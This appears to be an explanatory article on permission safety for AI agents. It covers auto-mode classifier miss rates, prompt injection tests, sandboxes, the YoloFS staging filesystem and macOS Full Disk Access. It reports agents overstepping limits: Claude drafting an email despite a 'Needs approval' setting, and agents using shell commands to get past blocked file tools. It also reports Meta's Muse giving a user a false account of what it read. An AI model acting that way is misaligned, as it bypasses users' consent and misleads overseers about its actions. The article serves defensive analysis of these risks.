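Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate for such cases could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those cases.

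In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, when someone asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

This weakens the case for model review, because users are better placed than a model to catch these mistakes. Sending every dangerous action with unclear consent to the user would catch more of them, but it would also bring back some of the permission prompts. Anthropic calls its auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

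The newer figures look better, although they measure different things. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In a pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacks designed to expose the classifier's weaknesses got past it 12 percent of the time before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward.

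Anthropic also paid another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average when the latest Claude models ran with no reviewer or other added safeguards, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Review made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Codex's Auto-review switched on, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code users, but wanted more independent confirmation.

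### Why an outside test found an 81 percent miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent evaluation of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts about maintaining software systems. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which items it covers, how far any damage could spread or how risky the job is. The researchers checked auto mode's decisions on 253 state-changing actions against an answer key. Auto mode failed to block 81.0 percent of the actions it should have blocked, plus or minus about seven percentage points.

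A small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent arises because the classifier never reviews edits to files inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions, or 36.8 percent. When the usual cleanup command was unavailable, agents tended to edit the underlying files instead, with much the same effect, and the miss rate on those cleanup tasks reached 92.9 percent. On the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

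The ambiguity probably explains much of the rest. These prompts make the classifier decide whether a vague instruction covers a risky action, and Anthropic had already found that most of the classifier's errors came from such decisions. Since AmPermBench contains only such prompts, the 81 percent figure applies to hard cases, not to an ordinary day's work. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Estimating how often auto mode would fail a particular person would also require knowing how often that person's requests are ambiguous, which neither test measured.

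In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) cite an outside miss rate "as high as 81%" alongside Anthropic's 17 percent, in a passage that doesn't mention the ambiguous prompts. They trained a small model to use less access, and the share of test runs in which it completed the task but used more access than necessary fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent. Such training would leave the reviewer less to catch, and Tu and Tu recommend it in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

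AmPermBench may be the more relevant warning for home users, even though its tasks are technical, because a request like "Tidy my desktop" is ambiguous in the same way as its prompts. The exemption for edits inside the project is harder to justify outside programming. A folder of letters and tax forms rarely has version control, so an unreviewed edit could destroy the only good copy. The paper *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) reports that version 2.1.288 of Claude Code still had the exemption.

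It is unclear whether Cowork shares this gap, because Anthropic's published test results are all for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers a browser extension with the same three approval modes as Cowork, "every action still gets reviewed before it happens" in Auto. That can't be literally true throughout Cowork, where a tool the user has set to "Always allow" normally runs without a check.

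### Which apps use a reviewer, and how openly

Anthropic has gone furthest in making review the norm. On October 22, 2026, it announced a switch to Auto as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps. The change extends beyond the desktop, since Anthropic also offers Cowork on the web, on phones and in the Chrome side panel. The Cowork version of the side panel was already using Auto by default by the end of August. In Claude Code, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

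In the side panel, review uses more of the user's allowance than the other modes do, but Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for it in August.

OpenAI's Codex has an auto-review setting, which was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it. Users could turn it off again at any time, but it applied to every tool in the session, so they couldn't leave file edits to the reviewer while approving emails themselves.

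The Claude chatbot was much less open about it in the same tests. With Gmail's draft-writing tool set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking. The researchers learned this from the browser's technical log, which marked the request as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt, though a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

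An unsent draft does little harm, and the researchers had asked for one. But the setting's name implied that the user would decide. Anthropic's help pages now explain what the setting does in Auto mode, but users still can't learn this from the label alone.

ChatGPT had no auto-review option in the walkthrough, but it seemed to use an automated check to block some actions. When the researchers asked it to send an email worded like a typical prompt injection, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. A check that can only add refusals may be annoying, but it never gives the agent access that the user would have denied. Claude's reviewer can give that access because its approval replaces the user's.

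### Predicting what the user would have chosen

The reviewers in these products apply broadly the same default rules to everyone, so they handle personal preferences poorly. Wu and colleagues tested a model that learns how each person decides and then answers permission requests as that person would.

The study recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as those for travel, health and banking. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. Five questions included data that the tool didn't need, to imitate an agent that collects too much.

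The predictor combines a language model with a second system that makes recommendations based on the decisions of people who gave similar answers. The language model receives the second system's high-confidence recommendations, along with the person's earlier decisions, age, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The researchers tested the combination on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the person's answer.

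Given each person's available history, the predictor was right 85.1 percent of the time. Out of 100 decisions, it would withhold about ten pieces of data the person wanted to share, and make the more serious mistake of sharing about five the person wanted to withhold.

Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when the predictor answered only if its confidence was high, which still means five or six mistakes per 100 decisions on average. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all 100 right would be about one in 300. High-confidence predictions also covered only 25.9 percent of requests, so for every 100 requests the predictor decided, the user would have to answer about 286. This would spare users about a quarter of the prompts, but the rest would still be frequent enough to wear them down.

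The predictor would help a new user much less. With no earlier decisions to learn from, its accuracy was 66.9 percent. Approving everything would have scored slightly higher, because participants had agreed to share in 69 percent of the test cases, but it would also have shared everything that people wanted to keep private. A history of one to four answered queries raised accuracy to 77.7 percent. Accuracy also varied widely between people. The predictor made no errors for 12.7 percent of users, but it was right only 49 percent of the time for one person whose choices differed sharply from one area of life to another.

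These scores probably overstate how well the predictor works, because the test used only answers of "always" and "never". It left out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which are likely the hardest to predict. The participants were also making hypothetical choices about data, so the results may not apply to moving and deleting files.

Even a model that perfectly predicted people's permission decisions would copy their mistakes. In the study, 97 percent of participants shared more than the task required at least once, although every permission question warned them that the agent or its tools might collect too much. When they wrongly believed a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues describe their assistant as a proof of concept and expect that users may have to stay involved in the decisions.

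## The case for confining the agent and making its changes reversible

Users and reviewing models have to judge a command before it runs, but its text often doesn't reveal what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs "cargo build", a routine command that turns source code into a working program. If an attacker has tampered with one of the program's components, the build can also read the user's SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers, and change the user's terminal settings. The permission prompt shows only "cargo build", so even a user who knows exactly what the command normally does has no reason to refuse it. A reviewing model that receives only those two words can hardly judge the command any better.

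The argument for confinement is that protection shouldn't depend on anyone's foresight. A system can limit which files a command can reach, whatever the command contains. It can also hold changes back or keep earlier versions of files, so that the user judges the result instead of the plan. A person who can't interpret a shell command can still understand that a photo has disappeared. Zhong and colleagues want the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files, to do both. Every read, rename and deletion on the disk passes through it.

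Reviewers still have some use on this view. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a reviewing model that can open the script a command is about to run, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. But scripts call other scripts, and some programs exist only in compiled form, which is much harder for people and models to read. Confinement and undo are meant to limit the damage when a reviewer misses something harmful.

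### How agents get around the existing guardrails

Most harnesses already restrict file access in some way. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six coding harnesses in spring 2026. "On, with fallback" means the harness can offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox if the command fails inside it.

| Harness | File tools inside the project folder | File tools outside it | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
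|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, block writing | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Block | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Block | 122 | Optional |

Some of these defaults have changed. Claude Code now starts in auto mode, and Cursor made its own form of auto-review the recommended default on May 29.

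The policies on file tools are reliable for those tools because the harness performs the actions itself and can identify which file each one affects. But the policies don't cover shell commands. If the harness blocks its reading tool from opening a tax return, the agent can still print the file with the shell command "cat". "Block" in the third column therefore doesn't mean that files outside the project are safe.

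Harness makers try to close this gap with filters that compare the text of each shell command with a list of patterns. Codex's default filter has 4,700 lines of code. But a filter that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, still has to catch "unlink", "find -delete", a line of Python that does the same, and many other alternatives. A command that is harmless in one form can also overwrite files when the agent adds different options.

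Filters also produce prompts that are hard to answer sensibly. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in one file outside the project. Codex wrote a script of several lines and asked for permission to run it, with an option to stop asking about "sed -i". That command can edit any file, so a user who chose the option to avoid a second prompt would have approved edits almost anywhere the agent could write.

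A sandbox restricts what a program can access, however the command is worded. If the operating system denies a program access to a folder, the program can't delete the files there with either "rm" or Python. But the boundary is hard to draw. A sandbox can stop legitimate programs that need files outside it, and it doesn't protect the files inside, which the agent can still delete. The fallback prompt has the original problem of asking the user to approve a command without showing what it will do. Failures of these three guardrails contributed to about half of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

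### How Cowork separates Claude's code from the user's computer

Cowork has had a sandbox since its early versions. Pluto Security, a security company, examined an earlier design on the Mac in which the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one), with the user's folders connected from outside. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes a newer design that runs shell commands and any code Claude writes in a Linux virtual machine, which Apple's or Microsoft's virtualization software separates from the rest of the system. Claude's file tools instead run directly on the computer, where the app checks each read or write against the folders the user has connected.

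These two boundaries protect against different things. If Claude wrote a faulty script for renaming photos, the virtual machine would keep it away from the user's mail and system files. Only the app's own check and any limits set by the operating system restrict the file tools, so their safety depends more on Anthropic having written that check correctly.

Neither boundary protects the files inside a connected folder. Anthropic says that in the edition of Claude Desktop that lets administrators limit folders, the agent can read, create and modify files anywhere in an attached folder and run code on them from the virtual machine. That edition works with local files as Cowork does. A bad script could ruin a whole Downloads folder without crossing either boundary. Claude is supposed to ask before permanently deleting files, but overwriting a letter with the wrong text can also destroy it, and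 Anthropic doesn't describe a similar prompt for overwriting.

The virtual machine also has drawbacks. An employer's security software can't inspect what happens inside it. If the virtual machine fails to start, Cowork can't run shell commands or code, but its file and web tools still work. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says users can fix one such fault on Windows by reinstalling the app or restarting a Windows service. One way to restart the service is to type a command, which is poorly suited to people who chose Cowork because it has no terminal.

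Most home users will encounter this design less often, because their new tasks now run on Anthropic's servers. The merged version of chat and Cowork gives them no option to run tasks locally. The temporary environment on the servers can't reach the user's home network, and Anthropic removes it when the session ends. The desktop app still checks each request for a local file against the connected folders and the permissions the user has set. Running the code elsewhere probably protects the computer from malicious code better than a virtual machine on the same computer does. But Anthropic warns that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does", so an agent in the cloud can still damage a connected folder or send an email.

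### Why Cursor protects Windows users less

Cursor is made for programmers, but its support forum explains the limits of its protections unusually clearly. In *Critical incident*, a thread in which a user reported that the agent had deleted their Documents folder, a staff member said that the External-File Protection setting covered only the tools for editing and writing files. It didn't apply to terminal commands such as "rm", although its name suggests that it stops the agent from touching any files outside the project. On a Mac, a sandbox called Seatbelt provided another layer of protection. Windows had no equivalent, so any command that the agent had permission to run could act anywhere on the disk with the user's own rights.

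Cursor's Windows sandbox changed during 2026 but did not steadily improve. In February, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) announced sandboxing for macOS, Linux and Windows. The Windows version ran the Linux sandbox inside WSL2, an optional Microsoft component that runs Linux within Windows. Haugland explained that most Windows isolation features suit browsers and don't support general programming tools. Cursor's *Terminal* still listed WSL2 as a requirement in May. Staff explained in the thread *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all* that without WSL2, the agent had to ask before every command.

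By August, forum posts described weaker protection on Windows. In *Agent Shell fails in Agents Window but succeeds in IDE mode*, a staff member wrote that the Windows sandbox only controlled network traffic and had "no filesystem isolation". A reply in *Sandboxed shell commands return no exit status* said that Cursor didn't support sandboxed shell commands on Windows and that newer versions hid the option.

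This doesn't seem to have changed by November 24. Cursor describes how its sandbox limits reading on macOS and Linux but doesn't mention Windows. Cursor also lists the systems on which a program can detect that it is running in the sandbox. That list included Windows in May but not in November. Under the recommended default, Cursor sends any command that can't use the sandbox to its reviewing model, currently Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The same command may therefore be confined by the sandbox on a Mac but run outside it on Windows if a small model approves.

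Protection against deletion has improved more clearly. Cursor now says that File-Deletion Protection, a separate setting, covers "rm" commands, and that External-File Protection covers deleting files as well as creating and changing them. It doesn't say whether External-File Protection now extends to terminal commands, or whether either setting would catch a deletion by a Python script. By default, the agent can still read files outside the project without asking, though users have been able to restrict this since October 1.

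Windows itself is only part of the explanation. OpenAI also found that AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suited apps whose access needs are known in advance, whereas Codex may have to run almost any program. Yet OpenAI offers native Windows sandbox modes for Codex, so a coding agent can be sandboxed on Windows, although the sandbox may be weaker than on other systems. Zed, another code editor, warns that its Windows sandboxes are sometimes weaker than its Linux and macOS ones.

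### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS to show what an agent could do freely if its changes were easy to undo. It is named after "YOLO mode", slang for letting an agent run without approvals. YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. It uses what they call staging, where the agent works as though its changes take effect at once, but the real files stay the same until the user accepts the changes.

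YoloFS keeps a list of every path the agent has changed. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store, applies the edits to the copy, and points the path there. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks its path as empty on the list. When the agent renames a file, YoloFS points the new path to the file's old location on the disk, so renaming a large video doesn't require copying it. Any path that isn't on the list leads to the real disk.

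YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed, renamed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the later snapshots, so the agent can go forward again if returning was a mistake, and the user can still inspect the abandoned changes.

Suppose the tidying job runs on a Linux computer with YoloFS, and the desktop holds two files: a passport scan named scan_0043.pdf and notes.txt, the user's only record of what a landlord promised. The agent gives the scan a better name and then deletes the notes as clutter.

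| Step | Files the agent finds | Files on the real disk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | scan_0043.pdf, notes.txt | scan_0043.pdf, notes.txt |
| Agent renames the scan | passport.pdf, notes.txt | scan_0043.pdf, notes.txt |
| Agent deletes the notes | passport.pdf | scan_0043.pdf, notes.txt |
| If the user commits | passport.pdf | passport.pdf |
| If the user aborts | scan_0043.pdf, notes.txt | scan_0043.pdf, notes.txt |

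After the deletion, the list has three entries. passport.pdf points to the original scan, and scan_0043.pdf and notes.txt are marked as empty. The agent receives a summary that names the deleted file. It could return to the snapshot it took after the rename, which would restore the notes and keep the new name. If it doesn't, the user sees both changes in a final review and can commit them, abort them or leave them staged. The agent can't commit its own changes. Once the user commits, YoloFS deletes the real notes.txt, so this review is the last good chance to restore it.

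Zhong and colleagues describe committing and aborting as decisions about a whole session. A user who liked the new name but wanted the notes back would need the agent to return to the snapshot between the two commands before committing. That is easy here because the deletion came last. If the agent had deleted the notes first, restoring them would also undo the rename, which the agent would then have to repeat.

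Staging can't protect files from being read, so YoloFS has to control access to sensitive files before the agent opens them. Each path can have one of five rules: allow everything, allow reading but ask before writing, allow reading only, ask about each access, or block all access. A folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a file or subfolder has its own rule. For example, a user could let the agent work freely on the desktop but require it to get approval before accessing a subfolder of tax returns.

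If a script then tried to open a return, YoloFS would pause it and show the user the file's path and whether the script was trying to read or write. If nobody answered in time, YoloFS would refuse access. This is still a permission prompt, but it names a file the user might recognize, and it appears whichever command tries to access the file. The user can also save the answer as a rule and change that rule later, and the change applies from the next access. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Cowork users had no such option, and access to a folder was hard to withdraw.

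### What happened in the YoloFS tests

Zhong and colleagues first tested YoloFS on 11 small programming projects with hidden traps. Each task called for a routine command, such as one that checks code for errors or deletes old build files, that also did damage its name didn't suggest. The harmful code was visible in a short script in the easiest tasks and inside a compiled program in the hardest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted all 11 tasks with and without YoloFS and was not told to look for damage.

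Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it disassembled the compiled program, found the problem and asked the user before continuing. Copilot also failed 10. Gemini failed nine and couldn't run the command in the other two. Codex's sandbox blocked the commands, and Codex then asked the user for permission to run them outside the sandbox. Because those prompts didn't reveal the damage the commands would do, Zhong and colleagues recorded these results as requests for permission, not as successes or failures.

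With YoloFS, Claude Code reversed the damage by itself in 8 of 11 tasks. In one, a compiled tool deleted two files when it should only have checked the code. Claude Code read the summary, judged the deletion unusual for such a tool and returned to the previous snapshot. It accepted the damage in the other 3 tasks. In one of these, a script copied the source files to a new folder and deleted the originals, which Claude Code treated as a normal part of the job. In the other two, it assumed that unwanted changes to settings files were expected. The real files were still intact in all 11 tasks because YoloFS had staged every change.

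The three accepted cases matter most for a job like tidying a desktop, where deleting files can look like part of the work. Anthropic's classifier had the same weakness, since most of its errors concerned what the user had agreed to. YoloFS leaves those cases to the user, who sees a list of affected files instead of a command. The list should be much easier to judge, but the test didn't include any people. Someone who approves every prompt without reading it may also commit eighty changes without noticing that one deletes the landlord notes.

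The figure of 8 out of 11 is also a poor guide to how often agents would correct themselves in ordinary use. The researchers designed the tasks by hand and kept each project between 10 and 41 lines of code to make the damage easier for the agent to detect. An agent would be less likely to notice a deleted file among thousands of others.

In a second test, Zhong and colleagues measured how much YoloFS interfered with 112 tasks. Each task involved a single file operation, such as copying, moving or deleting, and some of the files were outside the project folder.

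| Configuration | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut interactions by more than half without reducing Claude Code's success rate. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS needed no prompts and Claude Code averaged 0.8 per task. For files outside the folder, YoloFS averaged 0.9 and Claude Code 1.1. Codex with an ordinary sandbox needed as few interactions as YoloFS, so the stronger argument for YoloFS is that the agent's changes remain reversible.

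The comparison probably favors YoloFS somewhat. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to use shell commands, to keep differences between their file tools from affecting the results. However, Claude Code asks before running most shell commands but allows ordinary reading without a prompt. They also counted only interactions the agent needed to continue, which excludes the final review. If each of these short tasks were a separate session, adding one review would raise the average from 0.4 to 1.4. In a session with hundreds of actions, one review would add very little. A program answered all the prompts by choosing "allow", and "don't ask again" where it could, so the test measured how often users would be interrupted but not how well they would decide.

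### When sandboxes get in the way

People may turn off a sandbox that keeps stopping the agent from finishing a job. In *Running in Sandbox vs Allowlist*, a Mac user complained in 2025 that Cursor's sandbox "just struggles and fails simple commands". Staff pointed to a setting that brought back the older list of permitted commands. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to disable it entirely.

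Another Cursor user was editing Word files for a journal submission, which is closer to what people do with consumer apps. On their Windows computer, sandboxed commands returned nothing, and the commands worked only with full permissions. Asked on the bug report form what should have happened, the user replied that they didn't know exactly and were reporting the problem because the app had told them to. The cause was Cursor's unsupported Windows sandbox, but the user had no way to tell this failure from a deliberate block. Someone in that position will reasonably choose whatever setting makes the commands work.

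A sandbox that works well can have the opposite effect. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones, because they need approval only to go beyond the boundary. This is Cursor's own figure, and Haugland doesn't explain how the company measured it, but it is consistent with the low number of interactions that Zhong and colleagues recorded for Codex. Home users may also run into the boundary less often than programmers, since a task like sorting receipts rarely needs anything outside one folder, while building software can require files from all over the computer.

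### What undo can't reach

Undo can't protect a file that the agent has already read. By default, YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files outside the project but lets it read freely inside, so a passport scan on a connected desktop is exposed unless the user has set a rule for it. The agent can also list file names outside the project without permission, and a name like divorce_petition.pdf is revealing in itself. Aborting the session can't retrieve data already sent to the company that runs the model.

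YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't recall an email or restore a calendar entry that the agent deleted through a connector. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems could use the same approach, and in principle a mail service could hold an agent's messages until the user reviews them.

Keeping changes staged for a long time could also create conflicting edits. If the user edits a letter while the agent's version is waiting for review, somebody has to reconcile the two. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other tools. A careless commit might then replace the user's newer work with the agent's.

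YoloFS is also far from being a consumer product. It works with two versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and would need a different implementation for Mac or Windows. Users review changes by typing commands in a terminal. The researchers have published the code and connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini, but they tested it only with coding agents. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. In a test that involved preparing, editing and rebuilding the Linux kernel's source code, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary filesystem, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

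### The undo that ordinary users have today

Consumer apps offer much less. Anthropic's help pages from October and November describe no way to reverse the changes a Cowork task makes to local files, though one may exist. Apart from the deletion prompt, users depend on their own backups, which help only if made before the task began.

Cowork comes closest to staging when Claude creates a new file instead of changing an old one. According to Anthropic, finished files appear in the session, where the user can preview them before downloading. Tasks that users start on the web or a phone work with files saved to their Claude account, so a mistake there doesn't change the originals on the computer. But Anthropic doesn't keep working files that Claude hasn't handed over by the end of a cloud session, so users can't count on recovering an earlier draft.

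It is less clear what ChatGPT Work and Muse offer. Muse asks for confirmation before deleting a file, which may prevent a loss but can't reverse one. In the thread about the deleted Documents folder, Cursor's staff member recommended backing up important folders or putting them under Git, the version control software that most programmers use. Git suits people who already know it, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it doesn't track files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones, and that an agent can delete the history because Git keeps it in an ordinary folder.

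Backup programs that come with the computer are more realistic for most people. Time Machine on the Mac makes hourly copies while its backup disk is connected, so it can usually restore a letter that an agent overwrote yesterday. But it doesn't show which letters the agent changed, and it may have no copy of a file that the agent deleted within an hour of its creation.

Users can also imitate staging by hand. They copy the folder, connect only the copy to the agent, and compare the two folders after the task. They then replace the original with the copy if the result is good, or delete the copy if it isn't. This protects the originals from edits and deletions by the agent's file tools, but it takes up storage space and doesn't stop the agent from reading anything in the folder. The process takes a minute or two for eighty files on a desktop. An app could make the copy automatically before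 each task, without a new filesystem.

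## The case for operating-system control over broad file access

YoloFS would need a new filesystem, but macOS already checks every app's attempts to open certain files and can refuse them even if the app's own settings allow them. Supporters of operating-system control want to rely more on these checks because the companies that make agents benefit from broad access. An agent that can search a user's mail and messages is more useful than one limited to a single folder, so its maker has a reason to make access easy to grant and to say little about the risks.

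When a Mac app needs Full Disk Access, the app's maker writes much of what the user reads before granting it. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, points out that an app can ask for the user's contacts through a standard macOS prompt but cannot request Full Disk Access that way. It has to give its own instructions for finding the right page in System Settings. Tsai, a Mac app developer, argues that this makes it easier for an app to obtain the permission under false pretenses, because users have grown used to following an app's directions. If macOS explained the consequences of granting access, users would get the same explanation for every app.

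The operating system can also enforce the user's answer. If macOS itself denies an app access to a folder, a bug in the app's own check, such as the one on Cowork's file tools, doesn't give the app access.

### Access to one folder and access to everything

Much of this protection dates from macOS Mojave in 2018. Until then, according to TidBITS's *Mojave’s New Security and Privacy Protections Face Usability Challenges* (2018), the Mac's app sandbox applied only to apps from Apple's App Store. Mojave required all apps to get the user's approval before accessing each of several kinds of data, such as contacts, calendars and photos. Apple put the data of Mail, Messages, Safari and a few other programs behind one permission, Full Disk Access.

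According to Apple's description in System Settings, Full Disk Access covers all files on the computer, including Time Machine backups and some administrative settings for every user of the Mac. The separate switches for Desktop, Documents and Downloads are much narrower. An app with permission to open Downloads can't use it to read the user's mail. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025) quotes Apple's description and says that Apple presumably leaves each app to explain how the two permissions differ.

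According to Apple's newer support document, as summarized in Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026), an app with Full Disk Access can read, change, delete and export mail, photos and the data of other user accounts. On a shared family Mac, one person's decision to grant this access can therefore expose another person's files.

Apple says Full Disk Access exists for backup apps, which have to copy everything. A backup app follows fixed rules about what to copy, but as Shivam explains, an agent with the same permission can read a document, decide that it is relevant to a request, and act on what it found. The permission also applies to the whole app rather than to one task, so someone who grants it to let an agent find one old message has also granted it for next month's tidying job and any scheduled task that uses the Mac, until they switch it off.

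Commands that an app runs can use the app's permissions too. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) describes how macOS traces a command-line tool back to the app that launched it and applies that app's permissions. A tool run from Terminal, for example, can open whatever Terminal can. By the same rule, an agent's shell command should be able to read the Messages database if the app that runs it has Full Disk Access, unless the app runs its commands in a virtual machine, as Cowork does.

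macOS 27, the current version, has closed some gaps without adding prompts. Apple moved the database that records privacy permissions, so an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer change them, according to a post quoted by Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. The same post reports that macOS now also guards the data folders of a few selected apps, including Firefox. Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, describes a related change. When an app tries to open the private data of another developer's app, macOS now refuses by default, where it used to ask the user.

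When the operating system refuses access by default, users see no prompt that they might approve out of habit. Anyone who wants to allow the access has to change it in System Settings. But Crosley notes that the refusal looks to the app like a missing file. An agent could then wrongly tell its user that a document doesn't exist.

### What Muse read, and who allowed it

On September 19, 2026, Meta's Muse sent an article idea to Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc. The idea came from a private conversation in Apple's Messages app and mentioned an editor's message about a Monday deadline, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*. Aten had been discussing the new iPhone with a podcast cohost and had decided to keep his old one.

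Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* gives Aten's account in more detail. When he asked Muse how it had got the information, it replied that the Mac app could read incoming notifications but had no access to his chat history. Aten then found that Muse had been syncing the Messages database on his Mac, as far as row 187,462. He concluded from this that it had accessed thousands of items from his message history. He said that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse wasn't in the list of apps that had requested it.

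Meta replied on September 30. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse. Meta executive David Singleton said a bug in the app couldn't bypass these protections (NDTV Profit, *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*). He also acknowledged that Muse had given Aten a false account of where its information came from.

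Tests by outside developers support Meta's account of the role of macOS. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes a test in which Reece added code to his own Mac app, which like Muse has no sandbox, to try to read the Messages database. macOS blocked it. He then tried to have the app read the database through Terminal, but macOS displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Jeff Johnson, another developer, recorded Muse's first run on a clean virtual Mac. Muse could open the right page in System Settings, but only the user could grant the permission. Johnson concluded that Aten must have granted it at some point.

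Aten's later account may fit that conclusion. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) finds the description confusing but thinks a follow-up column suggests Aten turned Full Disk Access on and later off. If Muse could still read the database with access off, Heer writes, macOS itself may have a security problem.

The dispute is also about Muse's settings, where Aten said he found the Messages connection enabled after he had explicitly declined it. Because this is Meta's setting, tests of macOS can't show whether he turned it on, misread a screen or ran into a fault. Centrum.cz concludes that only an independent forensic analysis or a repeat of the incident could show which explanation is correct.

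Tsai thinks Muse asked Aten for Full Disk Access and that Aten either forgot granting it or didn't understand what he was doing. This seems the most likely explanation of how Muse got past macOS's restrictions. Muse's absence from the Full Disk Access list is weaker evidence against it than it might be, because Tsai's customers sometimes add an app to the list and find that it doesn't appear. But Tsai doesn't describe an app that had access while missing from the list.

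Even on the account most favorable to Meta, Aten, a columnist who tests agents for a living, couldn't tell from his settings what he had allowed. Tsai notes that macOS gives users no way to see what an app with Full Disk Access has done. Aten's most direct way to find out was to ask the agent, which gave him a wrong answer.

### Apple's warning and the steps behind it

Apple announced on October 2 that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. It did not name Muse or Meta, but wrote that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding. The people those users communicate with never get a permission prompt, and Apple added that this use of the permission can compromise their privacy too. No Film School's *Here’s Why Apple is Issuing a Warning* reproduces the full statement.

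The concern extends beyond Muse to ChatGPT, which has a plugin for Apple's Messages. Fortune (2026) reports a warning that if parts of an encrypted conversation end up on another company's servers, hackers or governments could seek them there. OpenAI says that installing the plugin doesn't upload the user's whole message history. Heer adds that Apple has a similar weakness, because iCloud device backups by default include Messages conversations in a form that Apple can decrypt.

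The new controls arrived on November 16 in the second test version of macOS 27.3. To give an app full disk access, the user opens System Settings, clicks a plus button and finds the app on the disk, according to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026). Previously, many apps were already in the settings list and the user only had to click a switch, or could drag an app's icon into the list.

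The default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders the user selects. A user who chooses "Bypass System Protections" instead must click a separate red OK button for each type of data the app could reach, then click "Turn On Full Disk Access", enter their password and confirm once more. A red stop sign stays next to the app in the Files & Folders settings.

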